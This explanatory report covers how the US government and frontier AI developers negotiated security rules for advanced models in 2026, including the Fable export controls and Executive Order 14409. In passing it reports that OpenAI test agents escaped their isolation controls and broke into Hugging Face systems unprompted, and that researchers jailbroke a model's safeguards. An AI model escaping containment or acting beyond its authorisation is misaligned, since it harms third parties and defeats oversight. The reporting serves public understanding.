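# How the US government and frontier AI developers set security standards for advanced models

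## The parties, the terms and the course of events

The US government and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models largely negotiate the security requirements for those models. As of 4 December 2026, Congress has passed no law requiring developers to submit models for government review before release, though a House bill of November 2026 would do so, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials have relied instead on a voluntary review process under a presidential order of June 2026, testing agreements with individual companies, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. In June the Commerce Department also restricted two Anthropic models using export controls, which are legal limits on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Tucker (2026), in *The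 government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the review process remained confidential.

### Models, weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code. Developers increasingly deploy them as agents, which work through long tasks in many steps without a person prompting each one. Lawmakers and officials define the frontier differently. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), bases its definition on a classified test of cyber skill.

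A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware, outside the developer's control. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with its "open-weight" model GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are part of the model's weights, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Others run alongside the model, including monitoring of customers' use and classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Safeguards also hinder honest users, since a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. When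 Anthropic introduced stricter classifiers in July 2026, it sent some routine coding and debugging requests to an older model for a time, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic relaxes the blocking for security professionals it has vetted.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a version of Mythos, the company's most advanced model, with extra guardrails that make it suitable for the public. A successful jailbreak of Fable, one of the two Anthropic models in the June dispute, would therefore give an ordinary customer Mythos-level capabilities. A thief who had the weights would hardly need a jailbreak, because the classifiers and monitoring would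 remain on the developer's servers and further training can weaken the model's refusals.

### Why cyber capability became the main concern

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human steering, it had found nearly all of them and written many of the exploits that turn a flaw into a working attack.

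Anthropic described three cases. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the flaws in all three cases by the time of the announcement. The larger total was harder for outsiders to check in April, because for many of the unpatched flaws Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let others confirm what it had known.

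Skill at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers break in, so it matters who gets access to a model first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Under the June order, which follows similar reasoning, the government may see a qualifying model early and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it before general release.

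On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to discuss the risk, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that by early May the press was reporting that the administration might order mandatory reviews of new models because of Mythos. The order that Trump signed a month later made the review voluntary and made cyber capability the only test for coverage, although government evaluators continue to examine biological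 and chemical weapons risks.

In July, an incident at OpenAI showed that models could be dangerous even without a malicious customer. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

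### The government bodies

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, is responsible for trade and industry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most controls on the export of civilian technology with military uses. These controls also cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, is a measurement laboratory that writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

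The small centre within NIST that tests frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware described the order in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* defines the centre's task as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent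 director.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June order, its director decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks, can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them, and helps private operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The Treasury, best known for public finance and its dealings with banks, received the job of setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs.

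The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, to co-manage CAISI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information. A Super Intelligence Force was set up in October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

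### The developers

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google and Meta develop frontier models alongside their older businesses. Elon Musk's xAI also develops frontier models, and the White House now lists SpaceX in its place. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that these five companies and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, signed the September accord.

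Companies take part in some of the arrangements and not in others. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May to give CAISI access to models before release, but Microsoft has not signed the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not on Tom's Hardware's May list of testing agreements. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they are customers and competitors of the companies whose products they help to assess. Amazon reported the alleged Fable jailbreak to the government.

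In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court in May, when Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI.

### Standards, commitments, contracts and rules

The word "standard" covers several kinds of requirement that differ greatly in legal force. In car safety, for example, a group of engineers might specify the speed and angle at which to crash a car into a wall, where the dummies sit and the highest force their sensors may record. That document is a technical standard, a written and checkable specification with no legal force of its own.

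A carmaker may then announce that all its new cars will pass the test. This is a voluntary commitment, and the company can drop it later without breaking a law written to enforce it, though its reputation may suffer. If a rental firm orders a thousand cars on the written condition that they pass, the condition is part of a contract. The rental firm can sue over a car that fails, but the carmaker owes nothing under that contract to its other buyers. Finally, the government may forbid the sale of any car that fails, which is a binding rule that applies even to manufacturers who never agreed to it. The same wall test can be used in all four cases, so readers can't tell from a description of the test alone who must pass it.

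American AI policy has rough examples of each. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten "key practices" for handling incidents in which an agent escapes its limits (summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). These are voluntary guidance, looser than a full technical standard. The September accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Government purchasing works through contracts, and under a July 2025 order federal agencies may buy only language models that meet the administration's "unbiased AI principles". The export-control directive of June 2026 was binding, and Anthropic complied by shutting off both models.

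AI agents lack even the wall test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent ended up booking the right flight. Finding a serious mistake along the way would require examining every step.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, signed on 30 October 2023, was the first broad federal attempt to oversee frontier models. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government, and it led to the creation of the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements with developers, which provided for access to major new models before and after release.

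Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a second order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The institute continued under a new name, doing much the same work.

The administration's own programme, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, followed in July 2025. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it had three pillars (faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security) and a stated aim of removing "red tape and onerous regulation". But it also gave CAISI the lead in assessing models for national security risks and asked regulators to explore using such evaluations when applying existing law. Another item called for making AI part of established incident-response practice, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak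 and Cihon, 2026) took that item as the starting point for NIST's work on the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the plan.

### Dates

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- 29 August 2024: The AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
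- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give CAISI access to models before release.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the export-control directive.
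- 27 June 2026: Anthropic announces that selected US organisations may use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test.
- August 2026: The voluntary framework for reviewing covered models is complete but unpublished.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the accord on internal controls and outside audits.
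- October 2026: Trump puts Clayton in charge of federal AI coordination.
- 16 October 2026: NIST, the NSA and CISA publish the ten key practices.
- 10 November 2026: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce a bill for mandatory pre-release reviews.
- 2 December 2026: Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA state that recent AI discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.
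- 3 December 2026: Officials and the accord's signatories set deadlines of 31 December and 31 January for the first steps, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

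## Export controls as a bargaining tool

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take two AI models off the market. That law was meant for machines, chips, software and technical know-how that leave the country, and a customer of a hosted model receives none of these. The model runs on a company's servers, and the customer sends a request and gets back only an answer. Lawyers disagreed about whether export law covers that exchange, and the first lawsuit on the question ended without a ruling. The order still took effect within hours. The department lifted it 18 days later, after Anthropic made promises about these models and future ones.

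### Lists, letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. BIS normally lists types of items, gives each type a classification number and attaches licence requirements to that number, so every exporter of an item faces the same rule.

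BIS can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation, and does not bind the company's competitors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, to restrict sales to Chinese customers that might have links to weapons of mass destruction. Broader public restrictions often follow.

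Under the deemed-export rule, if a German engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled design file in a Seattle office, that counts as an export to Germany. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and much of the legal argument about Fable depended on the meaning of that word.

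### The withdrawn rule on model weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration tried the list method for AI models by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and it capped exports of advanced chips country by country. Open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement because nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

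BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". In June 2026 Reddie described 4E091, the list entry for model weights, as a requirement that the bureau was not enforcing. The Trump administration therefore had no enforced control on model weights when it wanted to stop Fable and Mythos.

Enforcing 4E091, the export control on model weights, would have had little effect on ordinary customers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights mainly affects the developer's own foreign employees. Some of them may be the researchers best able to repair the safeguards the government is worried about.

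### The authority that Lutnick cited

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter of 12 June, so the public learned the legal basis from the press. Reuters had seen a copy by 15 June, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, the regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

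Harvard Law Review calls the second citation odd. Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in countries of concern might obtain the models, but he barred every foreign person, including Britons and Canadians. He also did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable or Mythos would have.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 18 June 2026), members of Congress asked the department to confirm that it had sent an "is informed" notice under § 744.22 and to identify every other authority it relied on. They also asked how it had evaluated the models and how it would handle future cases. The department had not answered Reuters' earlier questions about its authority.

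### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick restricted sending the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as expanding laws on the transfer of technology to cover the mere use of it.

Harvard Law Review explains why that expansion is hard to defend. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because a release must reveal the underlying technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable customer doesn't see weights, source code or architecture. The regulations even exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the original source code from it.

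One possible government reply is that access gives away the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The comparison with object code weakens this argument, because a determined outsider can also extract something valuable from object code, yet sharing it still does not legally count as a release.

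The other reply is that the answers themselves are exports. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. Working attack code sent to a customer in Moscow might fit that definition. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without identifying particular outputs. To justify a complete ban on these grounds, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

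In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the vote as a response to the traditional view that existing regulations don't cover such use.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no statute gave the department this power and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). According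 to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court did not settle the matter.

Under these arguments, the order was easiest to justify for foreign employees who handle the weights and hardest to justify as a restriction on ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected.

### From release to withdrawal

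Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, the version with extra guardrails, went on general sale, while Mythos went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Reuters reported that the government had also approved the launch, citing only one unnamed person close to the company.

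Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent what they had found. According to Rasser, about 24 hours of hurried discussion followed. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an administration official who said that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models.

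Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff and would last until further notice. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach.

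Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. Anthropic shut them off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An American address or credit card does not show whether a customer is a citizen or permanent resident. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a further difficulty with business customers. Many companies build the models into their own software, which sends requests automatically, so a foreign employee or contractor may use Fable without opening an Anthropic account. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

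On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official said the same day that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had led to the controls. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, with National Cyber Director Cairncross present. They had been talking to the government almost every day since the order, and Lutnick was holding regular calls with the company.

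The first concession came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He removed the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Export controls still applied to Fable. Lutnick also reserved the right to tighten the terms "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time, as quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

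On Tuesday 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His public statement, reported by Gold, described two weeks of work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required such approval, however, and the executive order signed four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing regime. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

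### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed what the company had agreed to do. Reuters saw the letter, and The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* carries the passage. It contains three undertakings:

1. Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models.
2. It will work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models".
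3. It will inform the government of any malicious activity.

The second undertaking matters most for later policy, because it covers both the testing and the release of models that did not yet exist. The passage contains no deadlines, measurements or penalties.

Anthropic published its own version, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the same day. It sets out four commitments and acknowledges that they combine existing work with new proposals. It does not specify which parts are new, but the company's earlier record gives a rough indication.

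| Commitment | What Anthropic already did | What it appears to have added |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Gave CAISI access to models at various stages of development, and let officials test Fable's safeguards before launch | "Expanded" early access, and Anthropic staff to work beside the evaluators |
| Information about safeguards and misuse | Published reports on threats and misuse | Advance copies for officials, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a place in the new clearinghouse for software flaws |
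| Joint research | Worked with CAISI for nearly two years | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power, with no figure |
| A common industry standard | Had started to draft a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Work with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation |

The first row shows that much of the package was old. In September 2025, nine months before the dispute, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) already described continuing tests by government teams. Outsiders could verify a few of the additions, such as membership of the clearinghouse, but they would struggle to verify "expanded" and "significant" because Anthropic gave no baseline for either.

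The two accounts also differ in scope. Lutnick wrote of any malicious activity, while Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Lutnick included future releases without qualification, but Anthropic offered early access only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic also did not promise to hold back a model until officials approved it.

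Anthropic's one immediate, measurable change was to train a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company could have done this without export controls, but the government says Anthropic refused its request for a fix, so the order may have sped up the work.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had recently filed for a stock-market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. An open quarrel with the administration or the prospect of another shutdown could have obstructed the listing, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

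### The supply-chain designation

The order came three months after a separate fight with the Pentagon. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company refused to allow its use for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on 6 March. Anthropic filed two lawsuits three days later, alleging unlawful retaliation, according to a chronology in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. The company was still fighting the designation in court on 15 June, when Rozenshtein called the government's legal position dubious.

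The two measures have different legal bases. The designation concerns whether the military and its contractors may use Anthropic's products, while the export order concerned which customers Anthropic could serve. But Hegseth publicly linked them when he celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though he does not base his argument on it. The available facts are consistent with both retaliation and genuine alarm about one model whose maker happened to have enemies in the government.

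### The case for acting first

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

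Anthropic's own claims lend this case some weight. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model with safeguards. It had also written that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who believed both statements and then heard from Amazon that the safeguards had a weakness had reason to hurry. Anthropic can restore a suspended service in a day, but nobody can take back attack code once a foreign intelligence agency has it. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney similarly argues that a sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because it stops the possible export first and leaves the technical argument for later.

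Anthropic had declined a request to pause Fable, but the legal threat led it to remove both models within hours of the letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an export order.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other companies' models could find the same minor flaws. It did not object to government power over releases in principle. Earlier in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model when outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company objected that officials had recalled a product with hundreds of millions of users over a single finding, through a process that was neither transparent nor fair. It argued that no developer could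 launch a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

Anthropic's account also has gaps. The company relied on its own tests to conclude that the jailbreak was harmless. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but those words are Anthropic's summary of their view. Sacks and Anthropic still disagree about whether officials asked for a fix that the company refused to make.

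The argument for speed explains the first days of the order better than the later ones. By 15 June the government was meeting with Anthropic's engineers and could have written down its concern and its conditions for lifting the order. It kept Fable offline for another two weeks without publishing either.

### No criteria, hearing or appeal

Anthropic had no formal chance to answer the evidence before the order took effect. It could apply for a licence, but doing so would not challenge the decision that it needed one. The negotiations that ended the dispute took place in meetings and private letters. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) observed in August that they left no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Other developers therefore can't learn from the case how serious a jailbreak must be to prompt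 such an order, or how quickly they must fix one to avoid it.

Maldonado suggests that officials could have handled the jailbreak much as the software industry handles security flaws, by disclosing it to Anthropic in confidence, setting a deadline for repairing the safeguards, and escalating only if the repair failed. The vetted access that Lutnick granted on 26 June suggests that a narrower measure was available for Mythos. It is less clear that a narrower measure would have worked for Fable on 12 June, because Fable was already on sale to the public and officials say Anthropic had refused to act.

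Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. Read literally, the letter barred a British hospital's security team but left American criminals free to use the jailbreak. Export law pushed the department towards that distinction because it regulates transfers to foreigners, not harmful use in general. The order covered every possible attacker only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

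The shutdown harmed customers who had no part in the dispute. British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it became unavailable, and Legion told the court that losing access threatened its survival. Maldonado expects careful buyers to spread their work across several suppliers, and expects foreign governments to regard American AI as something the US government can cut off without warning. Companies may also hesitate to report flaws in a model if doing so can lead to a recall.

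Another order remained possible after the withdrawal. The department had given up no authority, and its legal theory was still untested when the Legion case ended. Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion, warned in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that companies would face the same uncertainty until the government wrote rules through a public process grounded in statute. That uncertainty gives officials an advantage in negotiations, so it is unclear how voluntary the later agreements were.

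### Open weights and foreign developers

The June order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers. BIS could not recall a model by letter once the developer had published its weights, and the regulations' exception for widely disseminated software might protect further distribution. The government's only real opportunity to act comes before publication. At that stage its legal argument might be stronger than it was against Fable, because publishing the weights does transfer the technology itself. The government would still need to learn about the model in time and decide that the model was dangerous before the public had tested it.

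Foreign developers are even harder to control. BIS cannot order a Chinese company to stop serving its model from its own servers. Maldonado suggests sanctions or remedies under international law, but neither would work nearly as fast as the June letter. Executive Order 13873, which addresses foreign threats to American information technology, was designed for imports, so it would fit a foreign model sold in the United States better than it would have fit Fable. However, it would not stop people elsewhere from using the model to attack American systems.

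Before officials restrict an American model, Maldonado wants them to show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same capability. Anthropic claimed that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If Anthropic was right, the order did not stop foreign attackers from producing that exploit, and it gave Anthropic's customers a reason to try a model that no US authority can switch off.

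## Deciding which models are covered and who gets them first

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos. Section 3 of the order sets out a more cooperative way to handle a model with dangerous hacking skills. Officials test the model against a secret threshold, examine it for up to 30 days, and help its developer choose the first outside users. The order is public, but the framework officials wrote to carry it out is not. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings and then talked to reporters.

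### Section 3 of the order

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Under section 3(a), they must develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company can't insist on seeing its own result.

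Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. The developer can set conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and the government's use of the model. The developer and the government select the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The text the White House published contains no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no procedure for a company that officials turn down.

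Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in section 3 authorises officials to require a licence, clearance or permit before a company develops or releases a model. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the order relies on incentives to take part and does not make release conditional on approval. But section 3(c) only limits what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. It also rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

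### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, that draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The May draft had named the director of NIST, who works under the Secretary, but not the Secretary himself.

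Developers had a commercial reason to resist a 90-day review. Anthropic released Mythos 5 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, and a full review under the May draft would have taken longer than that. But a 14-day window would have left evaluators little time to investigate anything unexpected.

The shorter window did not change much else. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called it only a "minor win" for the technology industry because the government would still define a covered model and help choose partners. He said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. According to press reports relayed by Tom's Hardware, an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory from the start.

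### What the briefings revealed

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials showed companies the final version the next day but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that saw it rely largely on memory for its contents, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

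The most detailed account of the contents is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which draws on several people briefed on the meetings. Mitchell's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) adds details from her own sources. The table separates these press accounts from the published order.

| Subject | Published order | Press accounts of the framework |
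|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either (Axios) |
| Open models | No mention | Excluded (Axios), though officials are considering including them (Mitchell) |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Officials want models as close to public release as possible (Axios) |
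| Confidentiality | "Appropriate" protections, without details | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs (Axios) |
| Reviewers | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting others | Various officials take part in the review, not one office (Axios) |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can (Axios) |
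| Incidents before release | No mention | No process for public reporting (Axios) |

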